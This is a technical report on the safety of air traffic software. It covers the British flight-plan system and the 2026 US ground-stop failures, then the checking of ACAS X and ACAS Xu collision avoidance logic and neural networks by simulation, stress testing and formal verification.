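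The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the 2018 system or the 2021 rewrite because it thought they were unlikely to create significant safety risks. The failure that day created no such risk, but the panel recommended that the regulator also consider how much capacity a failure would remove when choosing which systems to audit. After the discovery about the 2018 version, the regulator said it would work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running through both a repeat of this error and errors nobody had specified in advance.

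### A flood on the American network

The American failure began in the network that carries radar data and radio communications. The FAA's account, published in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), describes about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds. These attempts disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the country's 22 en-route centres, and the instability spread to several approach control facilities. The FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m.

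About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so human controllers could continue to track aircraft and talk to them. The FAA depended on both the ground stop and the controllers' work with reduced equipment, because stopping departures does not separate aircraft already flying.

The FAA traced the excess data to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack and said that SMART, its new planning tool, was not involved. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*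 (2026) reported that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

Several explanations of the root cause followed. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that on 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made worse. L3Harris asked a router manufacturer for a software change as the lasting fix.

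The next day the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account, reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had tried and failed to install the equipment at El Dorado on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault on the primary fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network. Bedford called "bad installation" the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

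On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the Senate that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a data loop. He also blamed inadequate network monitoring and admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which promised to cooperate (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Juniper made the routers where the FAA says the flood began. Its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured and that the company was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked for new software (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

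A faulty line, a forced installation and incompatible routers could all belong to one chain of events, and much of the disagreement is therefore about who was responsible. But Hanson points out that L3Harris has not explained why the flood spread to centres across the country. If Bedford is right about the copper line, a backup connection helped to spread the failure, whereas the British backup had the same fault as the primary system.

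L3Harris also said that years of testing and qualification had not revealed the incompatibility. At the time, more than 70 per cent of the planned move from copper to fibre was complete, so old and new equipment had to work together. At El Dorado, they had to do so during an installation on a faulty line. Tests of each device alone, or of the finished network, could easily miss such a situation. A provider introducing a learned controller would go through a similar transition, and the operational design domain would have to include it.

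### What carries over to a learned controller

A learned controller could not respond to an impossible result by disconnecting, as FPRSA-R did. NATS had nearly two and a half hours after the disconnection before the first traffic limits took effect, but a human controller may have less than a minute to understand the traffic and take over from software that instructs aircraft. The handover is easier if no pair of aircraft needs a later instruction to stay safely apart, as British trainee controllers learn.

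It is also harder for a learned controller to set aside a single problem case. A flight plan can wait in a queue while the program processes the others. A learned controller could hand a problem aircraft to a person, but it would still have to keep all the others clear of that aircraft, even though it could not reliably predict the person's instructions to it.

In the American failure, 17 centres lost some of their radar and some of their frequencies on the same afternoon. A test that removes one radar or one frequency at a time would not represent such a failure, and a provider could not assume that a neighbouring centre would be able to help. A learned controller must therefore also survive shared failures, in which several centres lose some feeds while others continue.

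In both countries human controllers kept aircraft apart by doing their usual job with poorer information. A learned controller would take over part of that job, and the British terminals show that manual capacity can fall short once software does the routine work. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to match 80 per cent of FPRSA-R's capacity by hand, and expected them to make more errors. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified. If a provider used a learned controller to put more aircraft in a sector than people could handle, it would have a similar shortage when the software failed. Restricting departures would not relieve the shortage in time, because the excess aircraft would already be flying.

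Learned controllers differ most from conventional software in how their errors come to light. A neural network given the position of Devil's Lake instead of Deauville would still produce a heading or a level, usually without any sign of trouble. FPRSA-R also raised no error when it matched the wrong DVL, and its later check caught the mistake only because Devil's Lake came before the entry point. But its programmers could write that check because no flight can leave British airspace before entering it. Few bad instructions involve such an impossibility. A left turn may be safe in one traffic situation and dangerous in another, so a program that checks the turn must itself predict where the aircraft will go.

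A fault in a neural network would also be harder to correct. NATS could state exactly which plans would stop FPRSA-R, filter them out as an immediate measure, and install a permanent correction within 21 days. Engineers could reproduce a neural network's mistake by feeding it the recorded input, but they would find no missing line of logic, and probably no short list of conditions that identified every other input that caused the same mistake. They could retrain the network, but that might break something that worked, much as the 2021 rewrite removed a protection from FPRSA-R.

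Conventional software does have this advantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. NATS took ten months to discover that the rewrite had removed the check, and three weeks after the American ground stop the parties still disagreed about its cause. The British diagnosis depended on a saved copy of the flight plan, logs of what the program did, readable code and an old version to test. A provider could keep all of these for a learned controller except the readable code.

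## ACAS X: a computer-optimised collision avoidance logic checked by simulation and by proof

TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft, chooses its resolution advisories using readable rules written by engineers. Its successor, ACAS X, gives pilots the same kinds of advisory but chooses among them using a table of numbers computed by a machine. The FAA funded large simulations of ACAS X, a guided search for its failures and a mathematical proof about its advisories, and each revealed problems that the others did not.

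### From written rules to a computed table

TCAS starts by extending both aircraft's current paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small, it calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead. It assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, and then the lowest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. Engineers added many further rules to cope with sensor errors and varied pilot responses (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). The resulting logic is hard to modify (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

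TCAS can also fail when a pilot does something its rules do not cover. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended instead, as the human controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not allow it. Engineers later modified the logic for this situation.

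ACAS X uses a table that gives the expected penalty of each available advisory for each combination of positions, speeds and current advisory. Once a second, it looks up the situation and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilot behaviour and a list of penalties, from which a program computes the table. To change the system's behaviour, they change the model or the penalties and compute a new table.

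A program computes the ACAS X logic table by working through every state in a model, not by learning from examples or by trial and error, so ACAS X is not a trained neural network. (Researchers later trained neural networks to approximate the table of one version, ACAS Xu.) But checking ACAS X poses a similar problem to checking a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can usefully review by reading.

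*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists several members of the ACAS X family: Xa for airliners, Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr, then under development, for helicopters and air taxis. RTCA, the American standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018 and issued a standard for Xu in 2020. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues expected wide deployment soon after the 2018 decision.

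### Computing the table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a simplified early version in detail. It treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory with the seconds left before the pilot responds to it. A grid of 21 altitudes, 21 values for each vertical rate, 41 times and 23 advisory states has $21^3 \times 41 \times 23$, or about 8.7 million, states.

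The system can issue an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or issue none. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it. The pilot responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to a later one after 3 seconds. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in the next second if the system takes action $a$. Aircraft that are not responding to an advisory accelerate up or down at random, typically by about 3 feet per second squared.

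The optimisation penalises a near mid-air collision by 1, a first advisory by 0.01, a reversal by 0.01 and a strengthening by 0.009, and rewards each second without an advisory by 0.0001. With these values, an advisory is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit they chose the penalties somewhat arbitrarily. Raising the penalty for an alert reduces the number of alerts but, beyond some point, also reduces safety.

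Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state by starting at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is certain, and working back one second at a time:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost over the next $k$ seconds. For each action, the program adds the immediate cost to the probability-weighted average cost of the possible next states. It then keeps the lowest total across all actions. This accounts for every sequence of random accelerations in the model without listing them. The computation took less than a minute on one processor core.

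In one simulated head-on encounter, the intruder was climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. Fifteen seconds into the encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory, so ACAS X advised a descent. It strengthened the advisory when the intruder levelled off, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

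The computed logic surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, because it sometimes delays an alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. Waiting shows which aircraft is likely to end up higher, and so avoids an advisory that the system would have to reverse. The simplified version also never issues a first advisory in the last 5 seconds, even to a pilot who could react in 2, because in its model every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond.

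Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that the system can be less safe in flight when pilots depart from the fixed response it assumes. The ACAS X model therefore gives some probability to many different response times.

### Choosing an advisory from uncertain readings

The table assumes that the system knows the true state, but sensors are imprecise. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modelled the TCAS sensor with a typical bearing error of 10 degrees and altitude readings in steps of 25 feet. Their system therefore keeps a belief state $b(s)$, the probability of each state given the readings so far, and chooses

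$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a),$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best actions after that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intruder has a 70 per cent chance of passing safely. If it does, the penalty is zero for staying silent and 0.01 for issuing an advisory. If it does not, the penalty is 0.2 for silence and 0.03 for an advisory. The expected penalty is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ for silence and $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.03 = 0.016$ for an advisory, so the system alerts. It would have stayed silent if it had considered only the most likely state, in which the intruder passes safely.

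This approximate rule assumes that all uncertainty will disappear by the next decision, so it works badly when an action is worth taking for the information it provides. This is a minor fault in collision avoidance, because a climb or descent reveals little about the intruder. It could matter more in en-route control, where asking a pilot to report or hold a speed can settle whether there is a conflict.

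### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that jet airliners suffered about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. Because collisions are so rare, trial flights could never show which of two avoidance systems prevents more of them. Developers instead generate millions of artificial encounters from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft meet. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built one from nine months of American radar data. Their model first samples the starting conditions, such as airspeed and type of airspace, and then the changes in turn rate and vertical rate during the encounter.

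The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision when neither aircraft has the system. With it, 400 of these still do, and so do 80 others that would have been harmless without an advisory. The risk ratio is

$$\frac{400 + 80}{10{,}000} = 0.048.$$

The single figure hides how many of the failures the system itself caused.

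A 2012 prototype of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.0480, against 0.0896 for TCAS, so its risk was about 46 per cent lower. Kochenderfer and colleagues also mention a 54 per cent improvement, but this seems to be the prototype's remaining risk as a percentage of TCAS's. For a learned controller on the ground, a ratio of 0.048 would mean that the airborne system fails to resolve about one dangerous encounter in twenty. This holds only if the controller's mistakes produce encounters like those in the simulation.

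Results depend heavily on which encounters the testers use. When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos drew a million head-on encounters from the model used to produce the table, their logic allowed 3 near mid-air collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS. On encounters from the radar-based model, with realistic sensor errors, a fuller version allowed about 70 per million, compared with 143 for TCAS, so the advantage fell from more than fiftyfold to about twofold. Sensor errors explain little of this drop, since with perfect sensors the figures were 61 and 154.

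For a later prototype, Lee and colleagues cite reductions of 17 to 54 per cent relative to TCAS across three sets of encounters. The smallest reduction came from the largest set, which had 75 million encounters. In a separate set, alerts fell by 52 per cent. Together, the simulations are strong evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

They also exposed a gap in the model used to compute the table. The model did not explicitly include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. The 2012 prototype issued 10,363 advisories to aircraft on these approaches, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The team noticed because it had a separate set of encounters for parallel approaches.

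### Searching for the most likely failure

Random simulation rarely produces a failure in a system this safe, so adaptive stress testing searches for one. At each second of the simulation, a search program chooses the disturbances, here the pilots' actions when they are not following an advisory. The program uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a near mid-air collision, while ACAS X itself stays fixed.

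If $x$ is the disturbance chosen in state $s$, $p(x \mid s)$ its probability density and $d$ the distance between the aircraft at their closest, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each step before the end,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed reward of zero or more. The penalty $-d$ draws the search towards closer passes until it finds a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures the highest total belongs to the most probable one.

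The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the testers could not read. The search therefore chooses random seeds, which determine the simulator's random draws. Replaying the same seeds reproduces an encounter exactly, so the search can return to a promising point and try different seeds from there. The same approach would work on a neural network without anyone understanding its weights.

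Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 two-aircraft starting positions and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. The search was steering towards failure, so this proportion is not a failure rate. In a separate comparison, random simulation given the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions.

In one typical case, a crew received a climb advisory while above the other aircraft. During the 5 seconds before they responded, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below and took them back towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden climbs or descents, or pilots who at first moved against the advisory. Most occurred only when several unlucky events coincided, and Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be very rare in operation.

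The search found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions in three-aircraft encounters, including one kind caused by the design. When two aircraft have collision avoidance systems, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they pass above and below. In some of the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and kept getting closer. The developers already knew of this flaw, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

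A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. The reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X alerts later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The same comparison could be used to test a retrained neural network, by searching for encounters that the old version handled and the new one does not.

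The ACAS X team used the findings to guide development and assess the remaining risk, and the findings also contributed to the case for certification. Some failures did not call for a change. For example, earlier alerts could prevent some collisions after sudden manoeuvres, but they would also interrupt many harmless flights. Lee and colleagues thought the trade-off should reflect how rare those manoeuvres are.

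### Proving which advisories are safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) sought to identify the positions from which an advisory is certain to work. They used a hybrid model, which combines differential equations for continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory. They assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the aircraft with ACAS X does not turn, and that its pilot follows each advisory with at least a stated acceleration.

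Take a climb advisory, an intruder approaching in level flight and a pilot who responds at once. If the aircraft's vertical rate is $v_0$, the advised rate $v_f$ and the acceleration $a$, the lowest path that complies with the advisory reaches the height

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 & \text{until it reaches } v_f \\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v_0)^2}{2a} & \text{after that.} \end{cases}$$

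The intruder, at relative height $h$, is in the safe region for the advisory if $h < h_n(t) - 100$ feet whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who climbs harder than required stays above the lowest path, so the condition covers every compliant response.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), with $a = g/4$. Once it reaches that rate, its height gain after $t$ seconds is $25t - 39$ feet. If the intruder will come within 500 feet horizontally in 10 seconds, the advisory is safe when the intruder is less than $250 - 39 - 100 = 111$ feet above, because the aircraft has time to climb past it. If the pilot flies level for 3 seconds first, the limit falls to 36 feet above. Jeannin and colleagues also allow for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction at up to $g/3$ during the delay. For the advisory to be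 safe in that case, the intruder must be at least 177 feet below.

A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera shows that no near mid-air collision occurs in the model as long as the intruder is in the safe region of each advisory when the system issues it. The proof treats quantities such as the closing speed and acceleration as symbols, so it holds for any values that meet its conditions and does not depend on a particular version of the ACAS X table.

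The next step was to compare the safe regions with a prototype's table at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of its grid values. With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7 per cent of these points were "safe or unresolvable", meaning that either the table's advisory was in its safe region or no advisory was. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15.2 billion points, the table's choice was outside its safe region although a safe alternative existed. With an immediate pilot response, the share of such points was 2.4 per cent.

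In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and an intruder 1,200 feet above it was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both had carried on, they would have crossed in altitude before meeting horizontally, then passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table issued "do not climb", which levelled the aircraft off and left only 67 feet between them. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers began improving.

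In another counterexample, the system gave no instruction while an intruder 1,000 feet above the aircraft and 150 feet away horizontally descended towards it. An immediate descent would have avoided the intruder. If the system gave no instruction for one more second and the pilot climbed during that time, the pilot could no longer avoid the intruder.

The 2.3 per cent should not be read as a collision rate or a share of flights, because the grid has more points where aircraft are close together and many of the states are rare. The analysis also requires each advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it forever, so it rejects some that ACAS X would have corrected in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to later advisories. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations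 of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) explains that, under this broader test, an advisory is "safeable" if the strongest change available at the next decision would still prevent a collision.

A safe grid point does not guarantee safety nearby either, because ACAS X interpolates between points, and the advisory it chooses in the middle of a cell may not be the best choice at any corner. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

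### Different assumptions, different failures

The proof could not have revealed the three-aircraft failure, because its model contains only one intruder, which has no collision avoidance system. The stress tests found that failure but could not rule out failures elsewhere. When a search from one of the other 82 two-aircraft starting positions found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Jeannin and colleagues' check found the faulty "do not climb" advisory because it visited every grid point, however unlikely.

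Both methods test only for near mid-air collisions, so neither would have detected the excess advisories near parallel runways. Simulation from an encounter model was also the only one of the three methods that estimated how often failures occur.

The intruder has the most freedom in the simulations and stress tests, where it can turn, climb and descend. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, and that this limits the practical value of those analyses' guarantees. Jeannin and colleagues' proof does not cover an intruder that turns towards the aircraft.

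Pilot behaviour is a weak point in all the methods. The stress tests assume that pilots comply perfectly, exactly 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after a later one. Jeannin and colleagues' model also allows 5 seconds for a first advisory, but they checked the table only for delays of 0 and 3 seconds, so a point that passed may be unsafe with a slower pilot. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated pilots who respond at random times or ignore an advisory, but not pilots who do the opposite of what it requires, as one crew did at Überlingen.

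An exhaustive check also becomes impractical as the number of aircraft grows. In the simplified 2011 model, adding a second intruder with its own altitude, vertical rate and time to closest approach would multiply the 8.7 million states by $21 \times 21 \times 41$, giving about 158 billion. A third would raise the total to nearly 3 quadrillion, and a busy en-route sector may hold 15 aircraft.

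## The ACAS Xu neural networks: proving properties of a single decision

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns, but its table of turn advisories was too big for onboard computers. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks were a research prototype, and at the time no certified safety-critical avionics used a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test case for software that proves properties of neural networks.

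### From two gigabytes to two megabytes

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table of hundreds of gigabytes. They made it 180 times smaller by removing entries where neighbouring values were similar. That left 120 million states, each with scores for five advisories. These 600 million numbers take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. They estimated that older avionics could hold about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

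Seven quantities describe each state: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The first attempt was a single network with about 600,000 weights. It took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02 per cent of states. Where the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave a different one in 6 to 10 per cent of states. The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can reverse their order. With ordinary training, which penalises errors of the same size equally, more than a quarter of the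 turn advisories had differed from the table's. Julian and colleagues reduced this by penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory ranked best.

The single network was also 50 times slower than the table. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders at once, which requires hundreds of evaluations every second, so the researchers replaced the single network with 45 small ones. Each covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 weights. Only one network runs for any given state, so the set is slightly faster than the table. Together, the 45 networks take up about 2 megabytes.

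The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In simulation, it allowed 1,846 near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table. This was partly because the table included a penalty that switched on abruptly, which a network can only approximate with a smooth slope. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output. After a further change to the training, the figure fell to 1,451, a difference from the table that could be due to chance. The final networks alerted slightly less often than the table but reversed an advisory more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent.

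These averages do not rule out a bad advisory in a particular state. Researchers can check every entry in a table, as Jeannin and colleagues did for an ACAS X prototype, but a network also produces scores for all inputs between the grid points.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can cover all those inputs and applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. Each network scores the possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

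Reluplex checks a property by searching for a counterexample. To prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and dead ahead, it searches the region of matching inputs for one where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and is therefore the output. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole region.

The next step is to write the network as a set of constraints. A hidden unit that receives the weighted sum $u$ has the output $h = \max(0, u)$. Such a unit, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, has two cases:

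$$\text{active: } u \ge 0 \text{ and } h = u, \qquad\qquad \text{inactive: } u \le 0 \text{ and } h = 0.$$

Within either case, every constraint is linear, meaning that it involves only sums and fixed multiples of the variables. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can usually determine quickly whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. But checking every combination of cases this way is infeasible, because 300 units give $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

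Reluplex delays choosing between the cases by treating $u$ and $h$ as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It gives every variable a trial value, finds a constraint that fails, and changes a value to repair it, which may break another constraint. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

Reluplex limits the number of splits in two ways. First, it tightens the limits on each variable as it searches. If these limits show that a unit's $u$ must be positive, the unit is active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest. Second, when a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused it and abandons everything that followed from that split.

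In a test on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

### A network of two units, by hand

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$:

$$u_1 = x, \quad u_2 = -x, \quad h_1 = \max(0, u_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, u_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

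Suppose someone claims that $y$ stays below 0.5 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for an input that gives $y \ge 0.5$. It starts with every variable at zero and makes these repairs:

1. The output $y$ is too small, so it becomes 0.5.
2. Now $y = h_1 + h_2$ fails, so $h_1$ becomes 0.5.
3. Now $h_1 = \max(0, u_1)$ fails, so $u_1$ becomes 0.5.
4. Now $u_1 = x$ fails, so $x$ becomes 0.5.
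5. Now $u_2 = -x$ fails, so $u_2$ becomes −0.5. The second unit's output $h_2$ should then be zero, which it already is.

Every constraint holds, so $x = 0.5$ is a counterexample and the claim is false. Reluplex found it without a single split.

Proving a true claim takes more steps. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, and let the claim be that $y$ stays below 1.2. Reluplex now searches for an input that gives $y \ge 1.2$. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can exceed 1, but these limits allow $y$ to reach 2, so they do not rule out a counterexample. Repairs do not produce one. Setting $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.2$ makes the output large enough, but $h_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$, which makes $h_2$ zero and lowers $y$ to 1. After a few such repairs, Reluplex splits on the first unit.

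If the first unit is active, $x$ is at least 0. Then $u_2 = -x$ cannot be positive, so $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, $x$ is at most 0, so $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict $y \ge 1.2$, so the claim holds for every $x$ in the range. Checking every combination of active and inactive units would have taken four cases, but two were enough because the first unit's state determined the second's.

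### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to. The times are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same conditions: clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
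| 3. Intruder close, dead ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close, dead ahead and flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 50 |
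| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | False for 1 network | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away after a strong left: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 |

Reluplex disproved property 8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Property 2 also failed, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the property too strict. The networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give the clear-of-conflict advisory the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

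The local robustness checks covered five arbitrary input points for one network. For each point, Reluplex tested whether the advisory could change if every input value moved by up to $\delta$, for five values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same at 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same at 0.025 but could change at 0.05. If the inputs were scaled to a range of 1, as in Julian and colleagues' training, 0.025 is about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of bearing. Each check took between one second and four hours.

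Results at five points reveal little about the rest of the input space. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, one with slightly altered inputs. This proof involves twice as many units and is no longer restricted to a small region, and they managed it only for small networks.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Later verifiers are far faster. Most of the leading ones calculate guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier divides the input region, or splits a unit into its two cases, and calculates new bounds for each piece. A graphics processor can work on many pieces at once.

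*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between these tools. It includes the ACAS Xu networks and all ten properties, with the first four applied to every network, for a total of 186 cases. Each tool had 116 seconds per case. Three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

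PyRAT proved several dozen of the cases in less than 3 seconds each. Reluplex, running on older hardware, had averaged more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved property 1. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered as a baseline, solved half of the ACAS Xu cases. Vibecheck, which came second overall, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Reluplex had already found 36 of the 47 counterexamples. The other 11 come from the five cases it left unanswered and from 15 combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues had left out. The higher total therefore does not mean that the networks have more faults than Katz and colleagues thought.

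An ACAS Xu network of this kind has about 13,000 weights. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Size alone is therefore unlikely to prevent verification of a learned controller for air traffic. A controller that received five numbers for each of 15 aircraft and had two hidden layers of 256 units would have about 87,000 weights, fewer than many networks in the competition.

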